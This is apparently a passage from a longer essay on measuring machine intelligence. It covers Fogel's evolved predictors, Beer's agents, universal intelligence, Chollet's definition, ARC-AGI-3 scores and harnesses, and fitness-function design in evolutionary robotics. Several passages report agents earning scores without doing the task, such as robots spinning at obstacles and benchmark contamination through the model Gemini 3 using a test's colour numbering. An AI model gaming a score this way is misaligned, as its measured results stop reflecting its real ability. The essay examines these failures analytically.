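Fogel and Fogel (1986), in *Artificial Intelligence Through Evolutionary Programming*, used two strings that show what the states are for. The first repeats 0132. One state is enough to predict it, because each symbol always has the same successor. The second repeats 331022, where the first 3 comes before another 3 and the second comes before a 1. A one-state machine must give the same answer both times, and it has the same trouble with the two 2s, so it gets at most four symbols in six right. This two-state machine gets all six:

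| State | Reads 0 | Reads 1 | Reads 2 | Reads 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | predicts 2, stays in A | predicts 0, stays in A | predicts 2, goes to B | predicts 3, goes to B |
| B | never happens | never happens | predicts 3, goes to A | predicts 1, goes to A |

State B records that the machine has just read the first symbol of a pair. If a mutation changed one of the six predictions, the machine would still get five right and earn partial credit.

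The 1966 experiments started from copies of a single five-state machine. The three best machines each produced one mutated offspring, and the best three of the six survived. In *An Evolutionary Programming Approach to Self-Adaptation on Finite State Machines*, Fogel, Angeline and Fogel later reran one of the original tasks with 100 machines. A mutation could add or delete a state, change the starting state, or alter one output or one transition. Fitness was the fraction of symbols the machine predicted correctly, and the experimenters revealed another symbol every five generations.

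Fogel and Fogel's program found a perfect predictor for the string 0132 by the 20th prediction, after testing 348 offspring. The predictor had four states, three more than it needed. When the string changed to 331022, the program's accuracy dropped sharply and then recovered to five symbols in six. When the first string came back, the population could still predict it perfectly.

Scoring a predictor takes very little computation, since each symbol needs one table lookup. But a machine with enough states can simply store the string, so the 1966 experimenters deducted 0.01 from the score for each state. They also had machines predict a string marking the prime numbers, with a 1 at positions 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on, and a 0 elsewhere. The evolved machines did well with very few states, because primes become rarer as the string goes on. Only 168 of the first 1,000 numbers are prime, so a machine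 can be right 83% of the time by always predicting 0.

The experimenters then made a correct 1 worth as many points as there were 0s before it. Under this score the machines soon treated multiples of 2 and 3 as non-prime, and showed some signs of doing the same for multiples of 5. The string was the same as before, so the goal, which is the second half of the definition, determined whether the machines learned any arithmetic.

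The slides report that the evolutionary program consistently beat people who saw the last ten symbols. *Evolving Solutions that are Competitive with Humans*, by Lawrence Fogel's son David, more modestly describes the program as competitive with graduate students or slightly better. A program that matches graduate students at guessing symbols may be unable to do anything else. David Fogel defines intelligence more broadly, as a system's ability to adapt its behaviour to meet its goals in a range of environments. He applies this definition to the evolving line rather than to any one member, so a population that keeps finding new predictors could count as intelligent even if every machine in it is fixed. An experimenter who wants an intelligent agent, and not just an intelligent search, has to score adaptation within one agent's lifetime.

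### Minimally cognitive behaviour

In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003), Randall Beer defines minimally cognitive behaviour as the simplest behaviour that raises questions of genuine cognitive interest. The designer looks for a task that a plain reflex can't do, such as sorting objects into categories, and makes everything else about it easy.

In Beer's main experiment, objects fall one at a time toward an agent that can only slide left and right. The agent should catch circles and avoid diamonds. It sees through seven rays spread over 30 degrees, each measuring how near an object is. A network of seven sensory neurons, five interneurons and two motor neurons controls it. The neurons have adjustable time constants, so their activity can carry over from one moment to the next, unlike that of the six-number lamp robot.

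Fitness was the average score over 24 trials, with objects dropped from evenly spaced positions. If d is the horizontal distance between the agent and the object when the object reaches the agent's height, the agent scored 1 − d for a circle and d for a diamond. The distances must have been rescaled to run from 0 to 1, since objects started up to 50 units to either side. An agent that caught everything would score 100% on circles and 0% on diamonds, or 50% overall if the two were equally common.

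Seven of fourteen evolutionary runs, with minor variations in procedure, passed 90%. The best agent scored 99.83% on the 24 trials after 80 generations, and 97.08% on 10,000 new trials from random positions. It centred itself under the object and then scanned it by moving back and forth, although the formula has no term for scanning. Under a circle the movements shrank until the agent stopped, and under a diamond it ended with a large movement away.

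The agent's failures show that a score from 24 trials is only a partial measure of its ability. It missed some circles that fell between the positions used in evolution. It also caught any diamond that started exactly above it, because its network was symmetrical and nothing favoured one side. An agent could also pass the task by comparing widths, without detecting shape, because the diamond is about 42 units across at its widest and the circle only 30.

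Beer extended the approach to other abilities. *Evolution and Analysis of Minimally Cognitive Model Agents*, the abstract of one of his talks, lists short-term memory and selective attention among the behaviours evolved. Tasks like these take little computation to simulate and are easy to score. But a person has to choose each one, and an agent that passes all of them may have evolved a separate trick for each.

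### A score over every environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to remove the choice of tasks. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they defined an agent's intelligence as its performance averaged over every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent, a rule that picks each action based on everything it has seen so far. An environment μ is a program that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. E is the set of all such environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million.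 Υ is the agent's universal intelligence.

No computer can calculate Υ exactly. The sum has infinitely many terms, and K is uncomputable. If a program could calculate K, a slightly longer program could go through all environments in order, stop at the first one with a complexity above a million bits, and print it. But this program would be far shorter than a million bits, so the environment it printed would have a complexity below a million bits, which is a contradiction.

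The weights also depend on the programming language, because an environment that takes 10 bits to describe in one language may take 500 in another. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a suitably contrived language can produce almost any ranking of agents. With an ordinary language, the measure is still hard to game completely, since no single trick earns reward in every environment. But most of the weight falls on very simple environments, so an agent could get a fair score from built-in answers to those alone.

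In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Joel Veness describe a version that can be run. Their program generates environments by writing random programs in a tiny programming language. Short programs appear more often than long ones, in roughly the proportions that the formula requires, so the tester never has to calculate K. The agent interacts with each environment for a limited number of steps, and its score is its average reward over the sample. The more sophisticated learning programs they tested generally scored higher.

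Sampling makes the score noisy. If scores range from 0 to 1 and two agents' true scores differ by 0.01, each agent could need about 5,000 environments just to bring the typical error down to the size of that difference. For a population of 100, that means half a million games per generation. Giving every agent the same sample reduces the noise, but if the sample never changes, evolution can fit the agents to it, as it fitted Beer's agent to 24 starting positions. Many random programs also ignore the agent's actions, so running them provides no information about the agent.

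Legg's thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), proposed selecting agents with a smooth series of tests. The sampled measure could supply this series if the experimenter ordered its environments from short programs to long ones. But difficulty might not rise smoothly, because adding a few bits to a program can turn a game that agents can win by reflex into one that requires memory. The population would then receive no reward for intermediate steps between the two.

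### Efficiency in learning new skills

François Chollet objected to measuring skill at all. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that developers can buy skill at any fixed task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For one task, the core of his formula is a fraction:

difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

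The numerator measures how far the task goes beyond what the system has met before. If two robots learn to cross the same maze equally well, one after ten attempts and the other after 10,000, the first is more intelligent, provided neither began with a map. Chollet expressed all these quantities as the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute his full formula either.

An agent that steers well from birth owes its skill to the trials of thousands of ancestors, and Chollet's formula counts that skill as prior knowledge rather than as evidence of intelligence. To select for intelligence in his sense, the experimenter must give each generation unfamiliar tasks and score how fast the agents learn them. Turing's experimenter similarly judged child machines on their learning.

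### ARC-AGI-3

Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation has turned his definition into a series of tests. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the latest, a set of 135 small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action, including undo and clicking on a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the goal. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. The foundation has made 25 of the games public and keeps 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for its competition.

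The score depends on the number of actions the agent takes, and thinking between moves doesn't affect it. If a typical successful human finishes a level in h actions and the agent takes a, the agent earns (h/a)². Taking twice as many actions as the human therefore earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. The ratio is capped at 1.15 so that one lucky shortcut doesn't dominate the total. Later levels count for more than early ones.

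Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level without having seen the game before. The human baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two testers solved each game. A typical person would score much lower. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the public game logs that the average tester scored 48%.

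To guard against wins by luck, the designers required every level except the easy first ones to remain unbeaten through a million random actions. This makes the levels a good test but hard to use as a first fitness function. On the opening level of one public game, random play wins once in 355 attempts, so a first generation of 100 random agents with one attempt each would have about a one-in-four chance of containing a winner. On later levels, nearly all of them would score zero. The winner of a 2025 preview competition avoided this problem by training a small network to predict which actions would change the picture, which the official score does not measure. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games.

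The leading commercial models did far worse at the launch in March 2026, but their scores then rose quickly:

| Reported | Model | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official test | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Official test | 30.16% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official test | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public games, official harness | 13.3% |
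| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public games, OpenAI's settings | 38.3% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Withheld games, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Withheld games, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and returns the model's moves. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again each turn, with only its recent moves and brief notes to help. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old material instead of deleting it nearly tripled the model's score.

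ARC Prize's own tests support this explanation, though OpenAI has an obvious interest in it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both September scores. The Provider Adapter preserves reasoning and summarises long histories, while the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even at its lowest reasoning setting, 34 points more than at its highest setting without the adapter. Critics cited in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* attribute the record to heavy prompt optimisation, but this doesn't fit ARC Prize's description of the adapter, which manages memory and contains no advice about the games.

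Other harnesses do contain such help. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a harness from Duke University, developed on three public games, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game. On yet another game, the same model scored 0.0% with and without the harness. Strands Agents, which makes software for running models as agents, claims a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 in its own harness. The foundation cautions against treating such self-reported scores as evidence of general intelligence.

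Many people, including TNW by its own admission, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Under the standard conditions the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, so the model itself still improved greatly. The choice between harnesses depends on what counts as the agent. People remember their thoughts from one move to the next, so a harness that erases them makes for a poor comparison with human players. ARC Prize replies that a generally intelligent system should manage with the minimal interface, which also treats every company's model alike. For an evolved agent, the experimenter settles what counts as the agent in advance by choosing the encoding, which determines how much memory the controller has.

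With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, although the designers had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. ARC Prize still declines to call the model generally intelligent, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of the world. The foundation had said at the launch that even a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. But the test can no longer separate the best systems, only six months after the best of them scored half a percent. Used as a fitness function, it would now level off like those in Nelson and colleagues' survey.

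The test is expensive for large models. Astra's run in the Standard harness cost about $26,000, so testing 100 such models in each of 100 generations would cost about $260 million. A small evolved controller would avoid most of that expense, since the games themselves run at 1,000 frames a second or more.

### Could a lookup table pass?

All of these measures are based on what an agent does. The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that behaviour can't establish whether a system is intelligent. He imagined a machine built to pass Turing's test for one hour. Its programmers write out and store every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. After each message from the judge, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. The machine would pass, but it only retrieves sentences, and any intelligence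 it displays belongs to its programmers.

David Fogel makes a related complaint about Turing's test. In the original imitation game, a man tries to convince an interrogator that he is a woman, and succeeding doesn't make him a woman. Fogel instead defines intelligence as adapting behaviour to meet goals, but this definition is also about behaviour, so Block's argument applies to it too.

One reply to Block is that his machine couldn't exist. An hour of typing at 100 letters a minute produces 6,000 letters. If a sensible writer had only two choices at each letter, there would be 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ conversations, or about 10¹⁸⁰⁶, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block rejected this reply because a definition of intelligence should give the right answer even for impossible machines. That is reasonable for a definition, but a selection criterion has to deal only with agents that can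 appear in the population, and their genomes are limited in size. A million-bit genome can't hold separate answers for a billion situations. If the agent does well in all of them, it must be using a rule shorter than the list of answers. That rule could still be trivial, such as always predicting 0, so the right answers also have to vary in ways that no simple rule captures.

A small lookup table can still pass a small test. The ARC Prize Foundation released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying recorded human moves, like a small version of Block's machine. It has no moves to replay on the withheld games. Testing on unseen tasks therefore rules out lookup without anyone having to inspect the agent.

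The unseen tasks must also differ in kind from the ones the agent has practised. The foundation believes that developers, intentionally or not, have weakened its two earlier tests, in which the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another. A developer can generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on the solutions until almost every new puzzle is close to a practised one. While solving one of these puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 used the test's numbering of colours, although its instructions never mentioned the numbering or the test. Over thousands of generations, evolution can similarly fit agents to a family of tasks, so an experimenter would need to test them on new kinds of task as well as new examples.

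Block's main point still applies when an agent succeeds on new kinds of task, because two agents could behave alike and work quite differently inside. Finding out which kind has evolved requires examining the mechanism. Beer did this with his falling-objects agent, tracing its decisions from the movement of the whole body down to individual neurons, but its network had only fourteen neurons.

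## How is a fitness function written?

A program can rank agents only if it has a formula for their scores. In *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, Floreano and Mondada (1994) published one that later researchers reused and varied many times. They wanted a Khepera robot, controlled by a small neural network, to drive around without hitting anything. At each time step the robot earned

V × (1 − √Δv) × (1 − i)

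and its fitness was the average over the trial.

V is the average speed of the two wheels as a fraction of top speed, regardless of the direction they turn. Δv is the difference between the wheel speeds, taking direction into account. It ranges from 0 when both wheels turn at the same speed in the same direction to 1 when they turn at full speed in opposite directions. The robot has eight infrared sensors that detect objects within four or five centimetres. The reading of the most active sensor is i, which ranges from 0 when nothing is in range to 1 for the strongest signal.

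The table shows how the score is calculated for four robots. The last robot has wheel speeds of 0.8 and 0.7, so Δv is 0.05, and it is close enough to a wall for a reading of 0.3.

| Robot | V | 1 − √Δv | 1 − i | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still in the open | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Spins on the spot at full speed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Pushes against a wall, wheels slipping | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
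| Drives clear of the walls | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.7 | 0.41 | 2.23 |

Each factor stops one kind of useless robot from scoring well. Without V, a robot parked in open space would score highest. Without the straightness factor, a spinning robot would get full marks, and without the last factor, a robot pushing against a wall would too. Multiplying the factors matters as much as choosing them, because if Floreano and Mondada had added them, each of these three robots would have scored 2, only 10% less than the one that drives properly.

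The square root makes the formula penalize small differences in wheel speed heavily. The driving robot loses 22% of its score because one wheel turns slightly faster than the other, whereas without the square root it would lose 5%. A robot that spins slowly still gets a small score, at most about 0.15, which it reaches at four-ninths of top speed (4/9 × (1 − 2/3)). A first generation of random controllers, many of them turning in some kind of circle, will therefore have unequal scores, so selection can start.

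### What evolved on the real robot

The corridor formed a loop about 80 by 50 centimetres and was 8 to 12 centimetres wide, roughly twice the width of the robot. Floreano and Mondada describe in *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot* how every controller ran on the physical Khepera, one after another. Between trials, the computer drove the wheels at random speeds for five seconds, so that a controller wouldn't score badly because the previous one had got stuck in a corner. A generation took about 40 minutes. By around the 50th, after some 33 hours, the best controllers drove smooth, complete laps without touching the walls, and many repeat runs gave the same result.

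Even with a carefully engineered formula, the robots evolved some behaviours that its designers hadn't specified. The formula rewarded driving backwards as much as driving forwards, but the robots evolved to drive forwards, with six of their eight sensors at the front. Robots that drove backwards tended to get stuck in corners that their two rear sensors couldn't detect, and they soon died out. The best robots also settled at about three-quarters of top speed, which depended on the corridor, the response of the sensors and how often the network updated. A simple hand-designed controller could jam when an obstacle lay straight ahead, but the evolved robot never did, because of feedback connections between its two motor neurons.

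### How much the designer must already know

Nelson and colleagues sort fitness functions into seven classes by how much of the solution the designer has to know in advance.

| Class | What the designer supplies | Prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The correct output for each of many inputs | Very high |
| Behavioural | Terms for how the robot should move or react | High |
| Functional incremental | A series of scores, from simple abilities up to the full task | Moderate to high |
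| Tailored | Terms for full or partial completion of the task, often mixed with terms for movement | Moderate |
| Environmental incremental | One score and a series of harder worlds | Moderate |
| Competitive | A contest between agents | Very low to moderate |
| Aggregate | A measure of final success only | Very low |

The Khepera formula is behavioural, because no term in it measures how far the robot got. The lamp robot's score of 1 − d/2 is tailored, because its designer assumed that being nearer the lamp is always better. The all-or-nothing rule for touching the lamp is aggregate.

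Behavioural and tailored functions were by far the largest group in the survey, and designers mostly arrived at them by trial and error. Nelson and colleagues count it as progress when evolution produces the same behaviour from a function with less knowledge built into it, because the agents must then have got more of the solution from their surroundings. This is a reasonable way to measure what evolution has contributed, although an engineer who just wants a working robot may not care where the solution came from.

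### Scoring movements or scoring the outcome

In 2001 Hoffmann and Montealegre gave a LEGO robot nearly the same task as the Khepera, on a circuit with small obstacles along the walls. They scored only the distance it travelled, measured by a swivel wheel. Nelson and colleagues report that after 20 generations the best controller kept the robot moving without collisions and drove it slightly faster than a hand-written controller did.

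A path-length measure needs no term for walls, because a robot stuck against a wall adds no path length. It also scores curved and straight driving equally. A robot circling in open space with one wheel at full speed and the other at half travels as far as one driving straight at three-quarters speed, but the Khepera formula gives the circling robot 0.375 and the straight one 0.75. The outcome to measure must still be chosen carefully. Several groups have scored walking robots by their distance from the starting point, which in a looped corridor would give zero to a robot that had just completed a lap.

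Robots can score well for their movements and still fail at the task. In *Advantages of Task-Specific Multi-Objective Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, Trianni and López-Ibáñez (2015) repeated the corridor experiment in simulation with a different robot. They kept the three factors but used the plain difference in wheel speeds instead of its square root. Evolution produced robots that drove fast, stayed clear of the walls and spun round quickly at each obstacle, all of which earned high scores. But the robots always spun the same way, whichever way the corridor turned, so they got trapped in one part of the loop. None of the best robots covered even 20% of it. The Khepera had completed laps under almost the same formula, so the formula alone can't explain the failure. The corridor's shape, the new robot and the missing square root may all have contributed, but Trianni and López-Ibáñez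 didn't test them separately.

Floreano and Mondada's next experiment used a simpler formula and a richer environment. They put the Khepera in a small arena with a lamp above a black patch in one corner, and gave it a simulated battery that lasted 50 time steps. Driving over the patch recharged the battery, up to a limit of 150 steps per trial. The score was V × (1 − i), added up over the robot's life, except that the robot earned nothing while on the patch. A robot that spun in the open could collect at most 50 points before its battery ran out, while one that kept returning to the patch could collect nearly three times as many. After ten days of evolution, the robots returned to the charger periodically, choosing their route according to their position and remaining energy. Floreano and Mondada had specified this behavior through the battery and the arena, without a term in the formula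 for finding the charger.

### Fitness space

Floreano and Urzelai, in *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness*, compare fitness functions along three dimensions, which together they call fitness space.

One dimension runs from functional to behavioural. A functional score measures how the controller works, and a behavioural score measures the effects. Lewis and colleagues, for example, began evolving a walking robot by scoring how closely its network's oscillations matched a chosen frequency and size. A behavioural score would be the distance walked. A functional score can produce exactly the gait the designer had in mind, but it doesn't register a worn part that makes the robot veer to one side. (The terms clash here. What Floreano and Urzelai call behavioural is closer to Nelson and colleagues' aggregate class than to their behavioural one.)

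Another dimension runs from external to internal, depending on whether the robot can measure the quantity itself. Wheel speed is internal, while the robot's exact position is external because measuring it usually requires a camera or a laser system. The remaining dimension runs from explicit to implicit and reflects how many constraints the designer imposes, which can be roughly estimated by counting the terms in the formula.

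The Khepera formula is internal and, with three terms, fairly explicit. The fraction of the loop covered is a more implicit score, but it is external. Trianni and López-Ibáñez could calculate it easily in simulation, whereas the Khepera could not measure its position in the corridor on its own. This is a practical reason to score a physical robot's movements even when the designer cares only about the outcome.

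A designer can use fitness space to rank two functions, but it doesn't show how to write one. Floreano and Urzelai use an imaginary walking robot to illustrate the choice of what to score. A score for leg rhythm and distance might produce an efficient walk, but could need more generations and a larger population. A score for motor activity, plus a bonus for keeping the belly off the floor, needs no outside equipment or knowledge of walking, but it might produce a robot that dances on the spot.

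### What detail buys and what it costs

Floreano and Urzelai's main experiment scored only the outcome. A Khepera robot earned points for each moment it spent on a grey patch beneath a lamp while the lamp was on. To switch the lamp on, it had to drive over a black patch at the other end of the arena. A robot that reached the black patch but not the grey one earned nothing.

Whether this score worked depended on the genetic encoding. With a separate gene for the strength of every connection in the network, the best robots spent about half of each trial in the right place after 200 generations. With genes for rules that changed the connections during the trial, they spent about 60% of it there, and evolution reached that level faster. With a more compact encoding that gave all the connections into a neuron the same fixed strength, every robot scored zero in all ten runs.

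An outcome score can guide evolution only after some agent has succeeded by chance. If one random controller in 1,000 completes the sequence, a population of 100 should contain a success about once in ten generations, and selection can build on it. If the chance is one in a million, the average wait is 10,000 generations. Until then every agent has the same score, which is called the bootstrap problem.

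A detailed score avoids the wait by rewarding smaller things that random agents already do to different degrees, but the designer has to decide what those things are. Jakobi evolved an eight-legged robot with a four-case formula that rewarded walking forward when nothing was near, turning away from an object on the left, turning away from an object on the right, and backing off after a bump. Nelson and colleagues regard this as a roundabout way of programming a solution that Jakobi already had. Each extra term also gives agents another way to earn points without doing the task.

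For simple tasks, a more detailed fitness function may not speed up evolution. Gomi and Ide scored an eight-legged robot on its strides, its balance, the load on its motors and how often its belly scraped the floor, and got an efficient walk within 50 generations. Earon and colleagues scored a six-legged robot only on the distance it walked on a treadmill, and got a working walk in 23 generations. Distance alone was therefore enough, though the robots and controllers differed too much to conclude that the simpler score was faster. Even random leg movements carry a robot slightly different distances, so selection can favor the better ones from the start.

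A comparison on a single task also supports this. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and colleagues evolved a Khepera robot to push a box toward a light, using four different fitness functions. The simplest rewarded the total distance the box moved and subtracted half the final distance between box and robot. The most detailed used sensor readings and wheel speeds. All four produced reasonably competent robots within 250 generations, and the simplest produced the best. Nelson and colleagues caution that the result wasn't statistically strong enough to generalise.

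They nevertheless believe that complex behaviour will require outcome scores, because detailed scores mostly refine strategies that people have already thought of. They suggest using a detailed score until some agents occasionally succeed, then scoring only success while the agents compete with one another. Designers can also start the search by making the task harder in stages.

### Noise, starting positions and plateaus

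As with the two-legged walker, a single trial can give a misleading score. For some of their evolved robots, Floreano and Urzelai report both a single-trial score and an average over ten trials from different positions. One robot scored 0.42 in the single trial and averaged 0.50, and another scored 0.26 and averaged 0.30. When they moved the second kind of controller to a larger robot, it scored 0.018 in one trial and averaged 0.071, about four times as much.

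The typical error of an average score shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so halving the error takes four times as many trials. Scores that record only success or failure are especially noisy. Suppose one controller succeeds in 60% of its trials and another in 50%. With ten trials each, the worse controller will score higher about a quarter of the time, and the two will tie about one time in six. With 100 trials each, the worse one will still score higher about 7% of the time.

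This much testing is hard to do on a physical robot because it takes so long. Floreano and Mondada gave each Khepera controller one run per generation. Ten runs each would have stretched the first 50 generations from 33 hours to two weeks.

Designers can run more trials per controller in simulation. Keymeulen and colleagues scored each controller on 64 trials when they evolved a robot to find a target among walls, which made 832,000 trials for a population of 20 over 650 generations. The best controller reached the target on a real robot from 64 different starting positions. Spreading the trials over many positions reduces noise and removes the advantage of a controller that works from only one spot. Any gaps between the positions remain untested, which is why Beer's agent missed some of its circles.

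Late in a run, a score can stop distinguishing between good agents. Schultz and colleagues evolved a robot to herd another robot into a goal area. They awarded 100% for success, a fixed lower mark for getting the other robot close, and nothing otherwise. Quick and slow herders get the same mark under this rule, so there is no pressure to improve once most of the population succeeds. Nakamura scored the time a simulated peg-collecting robot had left over at the end, which keeps differences visible for longer. Noise makes progress stall sooner, because selection becomes nearly random once the differences between agents are smaller than the errors in their scores.

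### Weighted sums and separate objectives

When a behaviour has several parts, designers often score each part and add up the weighted scores. Small changes in the weights can change which robot wins. Suppose a good driver scores 0.6 for fast, straight movement and 0.7 for keeping clear of walls. A parked robot scores 0 and 1, and a reckless one that ignores walls scores 1 and 0. With equal weights, the good driver gets 0.65 and the others get 0.5 each. If movement counts for 20%, the parked robot beats the good driver by 0.8 to 0.68. If movement counts for 80%, the reckless robot beats the good driver by 0.8 to 0.62.

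Trianni and López-Ibáñez found this pattern when they evolved robots for their looped corridor with five weightings. With 20% of the weight on movement, evolution produced robots that stayed away from walls and didn't navigate. With 60% or 80%, it mostly produced fast robots that couldn't avoid obstacles. Weights of 40% and 50% gave better results, but nobody could have known that range in advance.

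The alternative is to keep the scores separate. One controller dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The good driver, the parked robot and the reckless robot don't dominate one another, so all three can survive. The search is meant to approximate the Pareto front, the set of controllers that no other controller dominates, and the designer picks one from it afterwards. Trianni and López-Ibáñez chose parents using the size of the region of possible scores that the solutions dominate, which favours a population with varied strengths.

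The runs with separate objectives produced parked robots, reckless robots, the quick spinners that the multiplied formula had favoured, and robots that followed the nearest wall all the way round. The wall-followers were somewhat slower than the spinners, so they didn't win under the multiplied formula, but they explored the loop far better. Runs with weighted sums produced wall-followers only occasionally.

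The multiplied formula did more often produce robots that scored high on both speed and clearance, because the whole search went into that one combination. Trianni and López-Ibáñez accept that a single score works better when the designer already has a good one, and that separate objectives may need more generations to match it. Their comparison also omits an obvious alternative, evolving robots directly on how much of the loop they covered. They used that measure only to judge the finished robots, because they had restricted themselves to what a physical robot could sense. In pure simulation, scoring coverage directly might have made the second objective unnecessary.

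Flocking gave a clearer result, because no single formula for it was available. Ten simulated robots had to travel together, with one score for how far the group moved and another for how closely it stayed together. Weighted sums of the two scores often produced a tight group that went nowhere, even with 80% of the weight on movement. With the scores as separate objectives, every run produced some robots that did reasonably well on both.

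A second objective can also solve the bootstrap problem. In another task, six robots had to switch off 18 beacons, each of which went out only when enough robots were close to it at once. Fitness was at first just the number of beacons switched off. When two robots were enough, runs eventually made progress, despite some long periods without improvement. When three were needed, most runs stayed at or near zero. Trianni and López-Ibáñez then added a separate score for the number of beacons each robot visited, and every run produced good teams. The extra score drew on the designers' knowledge that a robot waiting forever at its first beacon would be useless. But they didn't have to decide how much visiting was worth compared with switching off, and they could ignore the visiting score when choosing the final team.

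### The position in 2008 and later additions

When Nelson and colleagues completed their survey in 2008, the most complex behaviours evolved for real robots combined three or four simpler ones. For example, one robot found a peg, picked it up, carried it to the edge of the arena and dropped it. Nobody had shown that evolution could produce complex controllers in general, or a robot that could keep itself physically intact in a complex environment. Outcome scores had become more common since 2000, but most of the tasks were easy enough to solve with such scores alone. Researchers still largely did not know how to select for truly complex behaviour.

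Later work has studied selection pressures in their own right. Doncieux and Mouret's review, *Beyond black-box optimization*, separates goal refiners, which change what counts as a good solution, from process helpers, which only make a good solution easier to find. An objective that rewards controllers for working equally well in simulation and in reality is a goal refiner. A reward for behaving differently from the rest of the population is usually a process helper. It is also task-agnostic, so the designer can use it without knowing how to solve the task. The review found that researchers had proposed many such helpers in the preceding years.

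These additions made evolution more reliable, but they didn't clearly extend it to harder behaviour. The tasks Trianni and López-Ibáñez used in 2015 were about as complex as those in the survey. Researchers have since used language models to write reward code, which automates some of the work of choosing terms and weights. Published papers give little idea of how much work that is. Trianni and López-Ibáñez admit that much past research concealed the laborious search for a fitness function that gave good results.

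## How can partial progress be rewarded?

The bootstrap problem, in which every early agent gets the same score and selection can't start, gets worse with each step added to a task. In *Structured Composition of Evolved Robotic Controllers*, Duarte, Oliveira and Christensen gave a small wheeled robot, the e-puck, a three-step task: leave a room with obstacles, find a teammate at one of the four ends of a maze, and guide the teammate back to the room. Lights in the maze's first corridor indicated which way to turn at each fork.

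Suppose a robot scores 1 for completing a rescue and 0 otherwise. If one random controller in 50 gets out of the room, one in 20 of those reaches the right end of the maze, and one in 50 of those gets back, then one in 50,000 completes the rescue. In a first generation of 100, every robot will almost certainly score 0, and the first success will take about 500 generations on average.

Following Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux, Duarte and colleagues considered the bootstrap problem one of the main reasons that nobody had reported evolving controllers for complex tasks. Designers have tried to overcome it by rewarding simpler achievements, raising the difficulty in stages, making agents compete, and letting each agent learn during its lifetime.

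### Rewarding simpler functions

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) measured how much rewards for simpler achievements matter by removing them. Their agents were programs in Avida, a software world in which programs copy themselves imperfectly and compete for computing time. The ancestor had 50 instructions, of which 15 made it copy itself and 35 did nothing.

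In Avida, a program could run faster, and so reproduce faster, by reading in 32-bit strings and outputting the correct result of a logic function. The hardest of the nine functions was EQU ("equals"), whose output has a 1 wherever two strings agree and a 0 wherever they differ. A single wrong bit meant no reward. Only one of Avida's 26 instructions performs any logic: nand, which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and otherwise gives 1. A program needs at least five nand operations for EQU, plus other instructions to move the results around, and the shortest version the experimenters could write by hand had 19 instructions.

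They set the rewards according to the smallest number of nand operations that each function needs:

| Functions | Nand operations needed | Speed multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, OR_N (A or not B) | 2 | 4 |
| OR, AND_N (A and not B) | 3 | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

With all nine rewards in place, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU, compared with none of 50 when only EQU was rewarded. The EQU-only populations failed despite testing more genomes, an average of about 21.5 million each against 12.2 million. They tested more because their genomes tended to be shorter and so reproduced faster.

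The experimenters didn't need to know the route to EQU in advance. They also removed the rewards for one or two simpler functions at a time, in all 36 possible ways, and ran ten populations each way. EQU evolved at least once under every set of rewards. It evolved in 34% of these populations (124 of 360), compared with 46% under the full set, and chance could explain the difference.

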